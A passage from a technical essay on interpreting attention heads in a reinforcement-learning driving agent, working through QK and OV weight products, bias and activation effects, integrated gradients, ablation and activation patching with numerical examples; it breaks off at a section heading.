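$$W_Q^{\top} W_K = \begin{bmatrix} W_Q^{(1)} \\ W_Q^{(2)} \end{bmatrix}^{\top} \begin{bmatrix} W_K^{(1)} \\ W_K^{(2)} \end{bmatrix} = W_Q^{(1)\top} W_K^{(1)} + W_Q^{(2)\top} W_K^{(2)}$$

The result is the sum of the two heads' matrices. The network never uses this sum, because each head applies its own softmax to its scores.

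Suppose the example's network has a second head that looks for departing vehicles. Its matrix is the same as the first head's except that the closing-speed column has the opposite sign:

$$M^{(1)} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0 & -4 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad M^{(1)} + M^{(2)} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second head scores A at −0.6 and B at 3.3. If it also gives the ego vehicle 1.0, the attention weights are:

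| Matrix | A | B | Ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.943 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Head 2 | 0.018 | 0.892 | 0.089 |
| Sum of the two | 0.454 | 0.454 | 0.092 |

Both heads depend on closing speed more than on anything else. When A stops approaching, its weight drops from 0.943 to 0.598 in head 1 and rises from 0.018 to 0.169 in head 2. The summed matrix instead predicts that the network divides its attention equally between A and B regardless of closing speed.

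Dahra made this mistake in analyzing the intersection agent, which has four heads. Dahra multiplied the full matrices "for simplicity" instead of slicing them into four parts, so each reported entry is a sum over the four heads. A large entry still carries some information, since at least one head must contribute at least a quarter of it, but it doesn't show which head that is or whether another head partly cancels its contribution. An entry near zero carries no information, because four weak entries or two strong entries of opposite sign can both produce a sum near zero. Slicing the matrices and repeating the multiplication would fix this without any retraining.

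Heads with opposite preferences exist in trained networks. Kamath and colleagues asked a language model whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red, and found two groups of heads that checked the claim, which they call concordance heads and discordance heads. "Banana" with "yellow" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, and "banana" with "red" did the reverse. When they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads, the model's answer changed from yes to no. Adding the two groups' matrices would have hidden at least part of this mechanism.

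Nobody has reported such a pair in a driving agent. But Leurent and Mercat's agent has one head for traffic from the left and another for traffic in front and on the right, so some cancellation is likely, at least in the entries for the x coordinate.

Separate matrices still leave some ambiguity. A head may have a zero entry for closing speed because another head already attends to approaching vehicles. Elhage and colleagues note the same possibility for heads in language models. In that case, the zero would not be evidence that the agent ignores closing speed.

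### Attention without an action

M determines which vehicles a head attends to, but contains no information about what the agent does as a result. For example, concordance and discordance heads can both attend to the word "banana". Concordance heads then add a signal for a plausible property, while discordance heads add a signal for a discordant statement, which pushes the answer in the opposite direction.

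In the driving example, head 1 puts a weight of 0.943 on A, but this adds almost nothing to the output if A's value vector is close to zero. The direction and size of the effect depend on W_V, W_O and the decoder, none of which appear in M.

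## How an attended vehicle changes the action values

The formulas below also replace the decoder, which turns the vector h into action values, with a single matrix W_U that has one row per action and no bias. The trained network's decoder is nonlinear, so the formulas are exact only for the simplified network.

### From a vehicle's features to the actions

In one head, another vehicle i with features s_i has the value vector W_V W_others s_i. The head multiplies this vector by the attention weight α_i, W_O carries the result into h, and W_U converts it into action values. These steps are all linear once the weight is fixed, so they collapse into one:

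$$\text{contribution of vehicle } i = \alpha_i\, N s_i, \qquad N = W_U W_O W_V W_{others}$$

N is the head's OV circuit, traced from the input features to the actions. For the intersection agent, it has three rows and seven columns. Each entry gives the change in one action's value when one of a vehicle's features rises by 1 and that vehicle has all of the head's attention. With half the attention, the change is half as large. Action values are predicted rewards, so the entries of N, unlike those of M, have a unit that a person can interpret.

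The value vectors in between are much less informative, because multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse changes every value vector but leaves N the same. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls the OV circuit the opaque half of attention in language models and the QK circuit the readable half. Oskin decoded the attention heads of a conventional language model into vocabulary and found that the heads promoted incoherent words and ranked the word the model produced below 44,000th place. The driving agent is an easier case because N maps named features to three named actions.

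The ego vehicle's features do not appear in N. As Elhage and colleagues point out for language models, a token's effect on the output depends only on that token once the attention weight is set. The ego vehicle's state can therefore make A's contribution larger or smaller but cannot reverse it, because attention weights are never negative.

This restriction matters for a driver. An approaching car is a reason to brake before the ego vehicle reaches the junction, but it may be a reason to accelerate once the ego vehicle is in the middle of the junction. A single head with a linear decoder cannot produce both responses to the same car. The same factoring causes a language model to complete "keep … in" with "bay". Two heads could produce both responses if each had its own N and the ego vehicle's position determined which head attended to the car.

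### The direct path and the full sum

Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying the stacked outputs of the heads by W_O is equivalent to cutting W_O into blocks, one per head, and adding the results:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^{(1)} \\ r^{(2)} \end{bmatrix} = W_O^{(1)} r^{(1)} + W_O^{(2)} r^{(2)}$$

Here r is a head's weighted sum of value vectors. Each head therefore makes its own separate addition to the action values. The ego vehicle's embedding reaches the decoder unchanged along the direct path and adds D s₀, where D = W_U W_ego. The ego vehicle also has a value vector in each head, which passes through its own encoder and needs its own matrix, N_self = W_U W_O W_V W_ego. The whole calculation is then

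$$Q(s,\cdot) = \underbrace{D s_0}_{\text{direct path}} + \sum_h \Big( \underbrace{\alpha_0^{(h)} N_{self}^{(h)} s_0}_{\text{ego vehicle, by attention}} + \sum_{i \ge 1} \underbrace{\alpha_i^{(h)} N^{(h)} s_i}_{\text{other vehicles}} \Big)$$

Q(s,·) is the list of all three action values. With two heads, the sum uses five matrices of 21 entries each, so 105 numbers describe everything the simplified network does after setting its attention weights.

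On an empty road, the ego vehicle's own key gets all the attention in every head, so the action values are D s₀ plus N_self s₀ from each head. D alone therefore does not determine what the agent would do there. Elhage and colleagues similarly describe the direct path of a language model as helping to predict the next word from the current one alone, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but covering only what the other paths have not already supplied.

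Whether the direct path matters has to be measured for each network. In the number-comparing networks of Gross and colleagues, the direct path's entries had a magnitude of about 2.5. The OV circuit favoured the number it copied over the alternatives by about 22 on average, in the same units, so the direct path was negligible. It is unlikely to be negligible in a driving agent, because the agent's reward depends on its own speed.

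In the three-vehicle example, the direct path adds 0 to SLOWER, 0.5 to NO-OP and 2.0 to FASTER. The ego vehicle adds nothing through attention, and the single head has the OV circuit

$$N = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -3 \end{bmatrix} \begin{matrix} \text{SLOWER} \\ \text{NO-OP} \\ \text{FASTER} \end{matrix}$$

with columns for closeness and closing speed. At full attention, A's features (0.9, 0.8) would add 2.5 to SLOWER and −3.3 to FASTER. B's features (0.9, −0.5) would add −0.1 and 0.6. Multiplying by the attention weights from the QK circuit gives the action values:

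| Source | Attention weight | SLOWER | NO-OP | FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | – | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Vehicle A | 0.943 | 2.36 | 0 | −3.11 |
| Vehicle B | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Ego vehicle, by attention | 0.038 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 2.35 | 0.50 | −1.10 |

The agent slows down. On an empty road only the direct path would remain, and the agent would accelerate.

### When one OV matrix can stand for all heads

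Multiplying the full matrices W_O and W_V without slicing them gives the sum of the heads' OV circuits, just as it did for the QK circuits. The consequences are milder here, because the network really does add up the heads' outputs. A vehicle's true contribution is

$$\sum_h \alpha_i^{(h)} N^{(h)} s_i$$

If every head gives vehicle i the same weight α_i, the weight factors out of the sum over heads, and the combined matrix gives the vehicle's exact effect on the action values. When the weights differ, the combined matrix is unreliable because it counts all heads equally, even one that gives the vehicle no weight.

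Suppose the example has the second head from the previous section, which gives A a weight of 0.018, and that this head's OV circuit is −N. A then adds (0.943 − 0.018) × 2.5, or about 2.31, to SLOWER. The two circuits sum to zero, so the combined matrix wrongly predicts that no vehicle ever affects the action.

Trained agents do not meet the equal-weights condition. In Leurent and Mercat's agent, the two heads attended to different sides of the intersection, which is close to the worst case. Dahra combined both the QK and OV matrices of four heads, and reports that the heads attended to the same vehicles "in varying degrees". Dahra's combined OV matrix is therefore an approximation, and its error grows as the heads' weights diverge.

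### Why differences matter more than levels

If an agent picks the action with the largest value, changing all the values by the same amount doesn't affect its choice. If A added 10 to each of them, the car would drive the same way.

Much of what a Q-network computes is of this kind, because the present action is only one of many steps that affect the future reward. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) note in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* that the values of different actions in a state are often large and correlated, and they write each value as a baseline shared by all actions plus a residual for that action. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that an agent trained on the Atari game Seaquest had an average state value of about 15, while the gap in value between the best and second-best actions was about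 0.04.

A head could supply nearly all of that 15 without affecting which action the agent chooses, and a term of 0.05 that an analyst would discard as noise could change the choice. Claims such as "this feature raises the value of braking" are therefore incomplete without the feature's effect on the values of the other actions.

The level can change without changing the agent's preferences. Nagarajan and colleagues add a final layer to Q-networks that enlarges the average output but preserves the differences between outputs. In their example, it turns the outputs (3, 1) into (7, 5). Tracing an OV matrix to the outputs before this layer gives different entries than tracing it to the outputs after the layer, but the differences between actions are the same.

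*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows what goes wrong when an explanation relies on the level of state or action values. In one chess position, the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move by about the same amount. Older saliency methods measure the change in the state's value or the chosen move's value, so they highlight White's queen as important. Puri and colleagues instead apply a softmax to the action values and measure how much the chosen move's share changes.

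They then tested the maps on forty chess players, who had to solve puzzles. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with the new maps, but only 41% and 25% with maps from two older methods. This test measures how useful a map is to a person, which is weaker evidence about the agent, but it suggests that a map of the wrong quantity can be worse than no map.

Puri and colleagues' method also lowers a feature's saliency if removing the feature changes the relative values of the other actions, which seems wrong for explaining a choice. In the same chess position, removing a black pawn would improve a different bishop move, so they treat the pawn as irrelevant to the move that Stockfish played. Yet the pawn is part of why Stockfish did not play the other move. In the driving example, the rule would reduce A's saliency from 0.86 to 0.58 because removing A raises the value of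 FASTER above that of NO-OP, even though A's main effect is to make FASTER unattractive.

Taking the difference between two named actions avoids this problem. Subtracting the FASTER row of N from the SLOWER row gives (2, 5), the effect of each feature on SLOWER's value relative to FASTER's at full attention. Three actions have only two independent differences, so each head can pass on at most two numbers about a vehicle that affect the choice, however many features the vehicle has.

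### Policy logits and critics

In a policy network, the rows of N correspond to logits, the scores that a softmax turns into action probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, so adding the same vector to every row of N can change its entries, and even their signs, without changing the policy. In a Q-network, adding a constant to every action value also leaves the best action unchanged, but it changes the predicted reward, which is meaningful in itself and is used to compute the training targets.

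A greedy Q-network brakes whether SLOWER leads by 3.45 or by 0.01, but the size of the gap would matter if the example's totals were logits. The gap of 3.45 would then make SLOWER about 32 times as likely as FASTER, and the three action probabilities would be 84%, 13% and 3%.

An actor-critic agent has both kinds of output. The actor produces the logits, and the critic estimates the return from the current state. Training uses that estimate to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. One can also trace an OV circuit to the critic, where it has a single row showing which vehicles raise or lower the predicted return, but the critic does not choose the action. For example, a car that will hit the ego vehicle whatever action the agent takes should lower the critic's estimate sharply, but it gives the actor no reason to prefer one action over another.

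### Attributing the decision to slow down

In the example, SLOWER leads FASTER by 3.45. Multiplying the difference row (2, 5) by each vehicle's features and attention weight divides this gap among its sources:

| Source | Closeness | Closing speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 1.70 | 3.77 | 5.47 |
| Vehicle B | 0.03 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Ego vehicle, by attention | – | – | 0 |
| Direct path | – | – | −2.00 |
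| SLOWER minus FASTER | | | 3.45 |

The entries are rounded separately. A's closing speed contributes the most toward slowing down. It is enough on its own to outweigh the direct path's contribution toward accelerating, but A's closeness is not.

SLOWER leads the second-best action, NO-OP, by only 1.85. A contributes 2.36 to that gap and the direct path contributes −0.50, so the ego vehicle's own state matters much less to the choice between braking and holding speed than to the choice between braking and accelerating.

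The split of attribution between features also depends on where each feature's zero is. In highway-env, positions are measured from the centre of the intersection, so a vehicle exactly there gets no attribution for its x or y coordinate, even though its position is very important. Measuring from a different origin would shift attribution between the coordinates and the presence feature, which is always 1, without changing the vehicle's total. Totals per vehicle are therefore safer to interpret than the shares of individual coordinates.

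### Two routes for the same feature

The table above holds the attention weights fixed, but they also depend on A's closing speed. With fixed weights, reducing that speed to 0 would lower SLOWER's value relative to FASTER's by 3.77, leaving SLOWER 0.32 behind. Recomputing the weights as well puts SLOWER 1.02 behind. The additional 0.70 comes from attention shifting away from A.

A feature can also act by only one of these routes. If its column in N is zero, it can attract attention to the vehicle but adds nothing to what the head carries. If its column in M is zero, it changes what the head carries but not the attention weights. Setting one or the other closing-speed column to zero in the example gives three different networks:

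| Closing speed affects | Gap when A approaches | Gap when A stops approaching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention only | −0.27 | −0.68 | −0.41 |
| carried information only | 0.08 | −1.55 | −1.63 |
| both | 3.45 | −1.02 | −4.47 |

Even when closing speed affects only attention, it determines how much of vehicle A's closeness reaches the action values. The effect is far larger when closing speed also affects the value vector, because the head then gives the most weight to the vehicle with the most to contribute. A researcher can separate these two routes in a trained network by changing closing speed in the key alone or in the value alone.

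Kamath and colleagues added the attention route to their analysis of language models for the same reason. Without it, an analysis can miss most of a vehicle's effect. Vehicle B's entry in the attribution table is −0.01, but removing B from the scene raises the gap by 0.12, mostly because B no longer takes a small amount of attention away from A.

A large attention weight can also have no effect on the choice. Suppose the only other vehicle is C, at a closeness of 0.5 and moving away with a closing speed of −0.2. At full attention, C would add 0.1 to the values of both SLOWER and FASTER. The gap between the two values is therefore the same whether C gets 1% or 99% of the attention, and the agent accelerates either way.

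That conclusion holds only while no other vehicle takes most of the attention away from A. The ego vehicle's own value adds nothing in this example, but if its score rose from 1.0 to 6.0 while A and B were present, it would take 86% of the attention. A's weight would fall from 0.943 to 0.141, and the value of FASTER would exceed that of SLOWER by 1.18. The agent would then accelerate into A's path, even though A's features had not changed.

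## Activation functions, biases and further layers

M and N describe a network exactly only if every step they multiply together is linear. In the intersection agent, the middle steps of each product are linear. Dahra's layer list has no biases in the query, key, value and combination matrices, so multiplying them for one head at a time gives that head's true circuits between embeddings. The steps at the ends, the encoders and the decoder, are not linear because they have biases and, almost certainly, activation functions, which are fixed nonlinear functions applied to each neuron's output.

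### Which activation function the agent uses

Dahra's list contains only linear layers, but it is a PyTorch printout, which omits activation functions that the code calls directly. Leurent and Mercat call their encoder and decoder "linear" and name no activation function either. Without activation functions, almost half of the parameters in Dahra's network (16,640 of 34,243) would be in redundant layers, because two linear layers in a row cannot compute anything that one cannot.

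Readers can check which activation function the agent uses in the code of rl-agents, the library that the project page *social attention* uses to train it. ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, is the most likely candidate. It is the default in the feed-forward code of OpenRL, another reinforcement learning library, which also offers tanh, leaky ReLU and ELU. The examples below assume ReLU after every layer except the decoder's last.

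One can also check the trained network's embeddings for signs of an activation function. If a ReLU follows the last encoder layer, no embedding contains a negative number. If the encoder is linear, the embedding of a vehicle at y = 0.2 lies exactly halfway between its embeddings at y = 0.1 and y = 0.3, with its other features held fixed at any values.

### How thresholds mislead

Suppose one encoder neuron computes ReLU(y − 1) and passes the result to the next layer with a weight of 1. Moving a vehicle from y = 0 to y = 0.5 adds nothing to that layer, because y − 1 is negative at both positions, whereas the product of the weights, which is 1, would give an increase of 0.5. Within 100 metres of the junction, highway-env's y never exceeds 1, so this neuron never fires, but it would still contribute to a heatmap of M. With a threshold of 0.1 instead of 1, the neuron would respond to y, but only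 for vehicles more than 10 metres south of the centre.

The matrix can also miss an effect that the network does compute. Two neurons that compute ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y), each with an outgoing weight of 1, together produce |y|, a car's distance from the centre line along that axis. Their weight products are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so the matrix can show no effect of y.

In the decoder, thresholds also undo the neat division of an action value into one contribution per vehicle. Let c = 0.8 be the signal that a head passes on about an approaching car, and let p be the ego vehicle's progress, which arrives by the direct path and is 0 before the junction and 1 inside it. One decoder neuron raises the value of SLOWER and another raises the value of FASTER:

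| Ego vehicle | ReLU(c − p), added to SLOWER | ReLU(c + p − 1), added to FASTER |
|---|---|---|
| before the junction | 0.8 | 0 |
| inside the junction | 0 | 0.8 |

The same car makes the agent brake before the junction and accelerate inside it, a behavior that a single head with a linear decoder cannot produce. The weight products for c are 1 in both columns, so judged by them alone, the car would raise both action values equally and never affect the choice.

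### What biases add to the attention score

Even without activation functions, M would be incomplete. With biases, linear encoders produce the embeddings x₀ = W_ego s₀ + b_ego and x_i = W_others s_i + b_others. Writing P for W_Qᵀ W_K / √d_k, the score of another vehicle expands into four terms:

$$e_i = s_0^{\top} M s_i \;+\; s_0^{\top} W_{ego}^{\top} P\, b_{others} \;+\; b_{ego}^{\top} P\, W_{others}\, s_i \;+\; b_{ego}^{\top} P\, b_{others}$$

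Only the terms that differ between A and B affect how the head divides its attention between them.

| Term | Depends on | Between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| M with both vehicles' features | ego vehicle and vehicle i | remains |
| ego features with the others' bias | ego vehicle | cancels |
| ego bias with vehicle i's features | vehicle i | remains |
| ego bias with the others' bias | neither | cancels |

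M omits the term that combines the ego bias with vehicle i's features. This term gives each vehicle a rating that doesn't depend on what the ego vehicle is doing, and it can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. In the three-vehicle example, M gives A a score of 4.2 and B a score of 0.3. If the ego bias adds −3 times each vehicle's closing speed, A's score falls by 2.4 and B's rises by 1.5, so both end at 1.8. Each then gets 41% of the attention, whereas M alone would give A 94% and B 2%.

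The two terms that cancel between A and B still affect how attention is divided between traffic and the ego vehicle, whose key comes from a different encoder with a different bias. If these terms add 2 to the scores of A and B in the original example, A still gets 49 times B's weight, but the ego vehicle's weight falls from 0.038 to 0.005. With a single shared encoder, the ego vehicle's score would contain the same two terms and they would cancel completely.

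For linear encoders, one can correct M by adding the missing vector, W_othersᵀ Pᵀ b_ego, to its presence row, since the ego vehicle's presence feature is always 1. Without this correction, that row is close to meaningless, because the ego encoder's presence weights and first biases always act as a sum and the division between them is arbitrary.

Similar terms matter in language models. Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. In the relevant heads, the query's bias interacted with features that mark a correct answer, so the heads always tend to attend to correct answers. Features indicating that a multiple-choice answer is due strengthened this tendency. To test this explanation, the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B, the right one, and added them to a wrong option, and the model's answer changed.

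Biases also affect the OV circuit. With them, a vehicle contributes α_i(N s_i + c), where c = W_U W_O W_V b_others. Adding c to the presence column of N accounts for this term. The decoder's last bias adds a fixed amount to each action value. If that amount is larger for FASTER than for SLOWER, the agent has a constant preference for accelerating that appears in neither M nor N.

### Normalisation and deeper networks

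Many agents have components that the intersection agent lacks. OpenRL's attention encoder, for example, applies layer normalisation before the attention step and again before a feed-forward layer. Layer normalisation rescales each embedding x by the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its own entries:

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The learned scale g can go into the next weight matrix, and b acts as another bias. Subtracting the mean is also linear. The only nonlinear step is dividing by σ, which depends on every entry. For example, in the embedding (1, −1, 0, 0), the first entry becomes 1.41 after normalisation, before g and b are applied. If the last two entries change to 3 and −3, the first becomes 0.45 instead. A car's heading could therefore weaken the effect of its speed even if no weight connects the two.

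Kamath and colleagues linearise the normalisation by treating σ as a constant for one input, but the resulting matrix applies only to that input. Leaving normalisation out of the network avoids this problem, and researchers have trained at least one gridworld agent that way.

A feed-forward layer processes each entity's embedding separately, using two linear layers with an activation function between them. It can combine information from attention with what the embedding already contained, as the decoder does in the braking example. Each hidden neuron adds a threshold, and OpenRL's layer has 512 hidden neurons by default.

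In a second attention layer, the queries, keys and values all depend on the first layer's output. In a driving network, the agent could attend to vehicle A and use that information to decide whether to attend to vehicle B. If the other vehicles also had queries, B's embedding could encode that A is about to block B.

Kamath and colleagues traced a chain of this kind in the sentence about Aunt Sally. Early heads match a first name with the title before it and copy information about "Aunt" onto "Sally". When "Aunt" appears again, later heads attend to the word carrying that information, so neither set of heads explains the completion alone.

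The number of products grows quickly with depth. With the attention weights frozen and no feed-forward layers, information can skip each layer or pass through one of its H heads, so L layers give (1 + H)^L routes. Two layers of four heads have 25 routes, and six layers of eight heads have 531,441. The number of terms in the attention scores grows too. In the second of two four-head layers, a head can receive its query by five routes and its keys by five, so its QK circuit consists of 25 matrices instead of one.

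Later layers may also compensate for a change in earlier ones. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a word, another head in a later layer starts attending to it.

### Exact matrices for one state

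In any one state, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. If it is on, it passes its input through unchanged, and if it is off, it outputs zero. The encoder is then linear for that vehicle in that state, with a matrix J_i and a constant c_i:

$$x_i = J_i s_i + c_i, \qquad J_i = D_i^{(2)} W^{(2)} D_i^{(1)} W^{(1)}$$

W⁽¹⁾ and W⁽²⁾ are the weights of the two encoder layers, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Replacing the encoder matrices in M with J₀ and J_i, and adding the terms that contain c₀ and c_i, gives the exact score. Treating the decoder the same way gives an exact N as long as the attention weights stay fixed. Software that computes gradients can produce these matrices.

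This seems the best first step for the intersection agent because it needs no retraining. However, it replaces the single 49-number matrix M with a separate matrix for every vehicle in every state. The constants c_i can also differ between A and B, so terms that cancelled for linear encoders may no longer cancel.

A local matrix doesn't show nearby thresholds. For a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 0.1), the local slope at y = 0.05 is zero, but moving the vehicle 25 metres to y = 0.3 raises the output by 0.2. Averaging over many states doesn't reliably help. For the two neurons that compute |y|, the slope is 1 on one side of the centre line and −1 on the other, so the average can be zero. Counting how often each entry is positive, negative or zero in recorded traffic would preserve more information. With tanh or ELU, which are curved, local matrices are only approximations.

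### Training a simpler network

One could instead train an agent whose weight products are exact everywhere. Removing the encoders' activation functions would make M exact once the bias terms are included, but the agent could then no longer rank vehicles by distance in general. A milder option is the bilinear layer, which Oskin mentions as a way to expose structure in the weights of feed-forward layers. It multiplies two linear functions of the input instead of applying an activation function to each neuron.

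A bilinear encoder could compute the squares x² and y² that a distance requires. Its inputs to the QK circuit would be products of two features. Seven features give 28 such products, so M would grow from 49 entries to 784, which is still small enough to inspect.

The drawback is that the result is a different agent. It may drive worse, and even if it earns the same reward, it may have learned another way to cross. Its circuits are at best a hypothesis about the original agent's circuits. This matters much less when the aim is to study how agents can drive rather than to audit a particular one.

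### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients works on any differentiable network without retraining. It compares a scene s with a baseline scene s′ and divides the difference in some output F, such as SLOWER's value minus FASTER's, among the input features:

$$\text{IG}_j = (s_j - s'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + t\,(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_j}\,dt$$

The calculation moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real scene, adds up the slope of F with respect to feature j along the way, and multiplies by how much the feature changed. By the chain rule, the sum over all features equals the total change in F:

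$$\sum_j \text{IG}_j = F(s) - F(s')$$

This property is called completeness, and the slope at a single point lacks it. In the three-vehicle example, the slope gave 0.13 for the effect of A's closing speed on its attention weight. Integrated gradients, with a closing speed of 0 as the baseline, gives the true effect, 0.345.

The choice of baseline remains a judgement, because different baselines give correct attributions for different comparisons. A's closing speed contributes 4.47 to SLOWER's advantage over FASTER when measured from a closing speed of 0, and 5.80 when measured from −0.5, the speed at which B moves away. For a neuron that computes ReLU(y − 0.1), a vehicle at y = 0.3 gets an attribution of 0.2 from a baseline of 0 and −0.2 from a baseline of 0.5.

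An all-zero baseline is a common default but an odd choice for traffic. Halfway along the path from the baseline to the input, every vehicle has a presence of 0.5, and a car driving east has a heading with cosine 0.5 and sine 0, which doesn't correspond to any direction. Such inputs never occurred in training. A baseline with the same vehicles farther away would be more natural, but presence would then receive zero attribution because it doesn't change. Dahra averaged integrated gradients over 30 episodes and found presence among the important features, but didn't name a baseline, which makes the finding hard to interpret.

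Integrated gradients also gives one total per feature and does not separate the QK route from the OV route.

### Learned features and readable values

Two further approaches come from language models and were developed outside reinforcement learning. To find the features whose pairs explain an attention score, Kamath and colleagues train sparse autoencoders, networks that express each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If the query side consists of features f_m with strengths a_m, and the key side of features g_n with strengths a′_n, the score becomes

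$$e = \sum_m \sum_n a_m a'_n\, f_m^{\top} P\, g_n + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features account for the score. This works even when an encoder contains thresholds, because the feature strengths already include the effects of earlier activation functions. In a driving agent, a feature might mean "close and approaching from the left", which no single column of M can represent.

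Researchers can also test the pairs by suppressing features. When asked in French for the opposite of "petit", the model answers "grand". When the researchers suppressed the features for "opposite" in the queries of the relevant heads, the model gave synonyms of "petit" instead.

The method requires training the autoencoders and working out what each feature means. Whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct goes into error terms, and in the multiple-choice example these hid how the model had recognised the correct answer. Explanations that pass through feed-forward layers may also be specific to one prompt. For an agent with only seven features per vehicle, local matrices are probably the better choice.

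Oskin changes the attention layer itself. The value vector passes through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1:

$$v_i = \sigma(W_V x_i)$$

Each entry of v_i then detects whether some feature is present, and training penalties push it to respond rarely and decisively. The output matrix W_O is unconstrained. When Oskin tied the output to the vocabulary instead, the values collapsed to constants that did not depend on the input.

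The sigmoid comes between W_V and W_O, so they can't be multiplied together and N no longer exists as a single matrix. An analyst would name each detector from the vehicles that activate it and then, if the decoder is linear, read its effect on the actions from W_U W_O. The sigmoid also gives each value entry a fixed scale, which ordinary value vectors lack.

In five designs with 125 million parameters, between 44% and 62% of the value entries became clear, selective detectors. The designs performed about as well as a conventional model on language tests, although the one with only bounded values did worse on one measure of word prediction. Each result comes from a single training run, and some mixtures of bounded and ordinary heads failed to train stably. An average of detectors may also suit a driving agent less well than a language model, because a vehicle's exact speed and distance can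 determine whether a gap is safe, and a detector that outputs only values near 0 or 1 discards most of that information.

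## Interventions that test a proposed circuit

A product of weights shows how a head would process any given vehicle, but not which vehicles the agent encounters, what the decoder does with the head's output, or whether another head supplies the same information. A large closing-speed entry in N therefore only suggests a hypothesis, such as that the agent brakes because A is closing in. To test it, a researcher changes only A's closing speed inside the running network and checks whether the action values change as predicted.

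Hypotheses drawn from attention maps also need to be tested by intervention. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (Askari, Teymourian and colleagues, 2026) studied attention networks that build a delivery route one city at a time. In a network called LEHD, the current city attended to the next city on the route and to several that LEHD would choose later, which looked like planning ahead. The researchers took the second-best next city, worked out the route that would follow from it, and strengthened the internal signals for the cities two to five steps along that route. This shifted LEHD's choice towards the second-best city, although they had not changed that city's own representation. Random changes of the same size did not change the decision.

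### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output to measure the change in the action values. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many recorded scenes, and resampling ablation uses its output from another random scene.

The choice can decide the result. In the three-vehicle example, the head adds 5.45 to SLOWER's lead over FASTER and the direct path takes away 2. Suppose that A approaches in half of the recorded scenes and has stopped approaching in the other half, where the head adds only 0.98. Replacing the head's output then gives:

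| Replacement | SLOWER minus FASTER | Action |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.45 | SLOWER |
| zeros | −2.00 | FASTER |
| average of all scenes | 1.22 | SLOWER |
| output from a scene where A approaches | 3.45 | SLOWER |
| output from a scene where A has stopped approaching | −1.02 | FASTER |

Suppose an attention head in a driving agent pushes the agent towards braking in every scene. Zero ablation removes everything the head does, including this constant push. Mean ablation keeps the push and removes only what varies between scenes, so the car still brakes. A researcher who reports that ablating the head had no effect on the action should say which kind of ablation they used.

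Ablation can also give the decoder inputs unlike any it received in training. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing reward models, raises this problem specifically for zero ablation. Replacing a head's output with its average can be just as unnatural. If the output represents a car coming from the left in half the scenes and from the right in the other half, the average may represent a car in the middle of the junction. Resampling uses outputs that the head does produce, but it can still combine them with the wrong ego vehicle, such as one already inside the junction.

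The softmax makes it easy to remove a vehicle incorrectly. Setting A's attention weight to zero after the softmax leaves B and the ego vehicle with weights of 0.019 and 0.038, which sum to 0.057, whereas the trained network's weights always sum to 1. Leaving A out of the softmax raises those weights to 0.33 and 0.67, as if A were not there. Setting A's key to zero gives A a score of 0 rather than minus infinity, so A keeps 20% of the attention.

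If ablating a component has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant. In Kamath and colleagues' language model, later heads may have compensated for the ablation. The intersection agent has only one attention layer, so it has no later heads to compensate, but its two heads may carry the same information about A to a decoder that needs only one copy. In that case, removing either head alone would not change the action, but removing both would.

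### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two scenes that differ in one respect, such as whether A is approaching. The researcher runs the network on both and stores its internal values. The researcher then reruns the scene where A is not approaching, replacing one internal value with the corresponding value from the other scene. If the agent now brakes, that value carries information that affects braking.

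*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the method to robot policies that follow verbal instructions, defines the effect of a patch as

$$\text{effect} = \mathcal{M}(a \leftarrow a^{\text{clean}}) - \mathcal{M}(a^{\text{corrupt}})$$

Here a is the patched value, "clean" is the scene that shows the behaviour, and "corrupt" is the scene that lacks it. 𝓜 is a number computed from the output, such as SLOWER's value minus FASTER's. Dividing the patch's effect on 𝓜 by the difference in 𝓜 between the two scenes gives a score, where 1 means the patch restores the behaviour completely.

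Researchers can patch a whole layer, one head, one neuron or one direction in the embedding space. Each measurement needs its own run, so a detailed search of a large model takes a lot of compute. With two heads and at most 15 vehicles, the intersection agent has only 60 keys and values to patch, so a researcher can try them all.

Patching inserts a value from a real scene, which avoids the worst artefacts of zero ablation. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, warns that the value may not fit its new context, and that the behaviour may depend on a combination of values that no single patch transfers. It recommends combining patching with ablation and with control patches of unrelated states. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), drawing on earlier work on methods, similarly cautions that a patching result is evidence of a causal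 contribution in one particular setup and does not explain the whole algorithm.

### The key and the value tested separately

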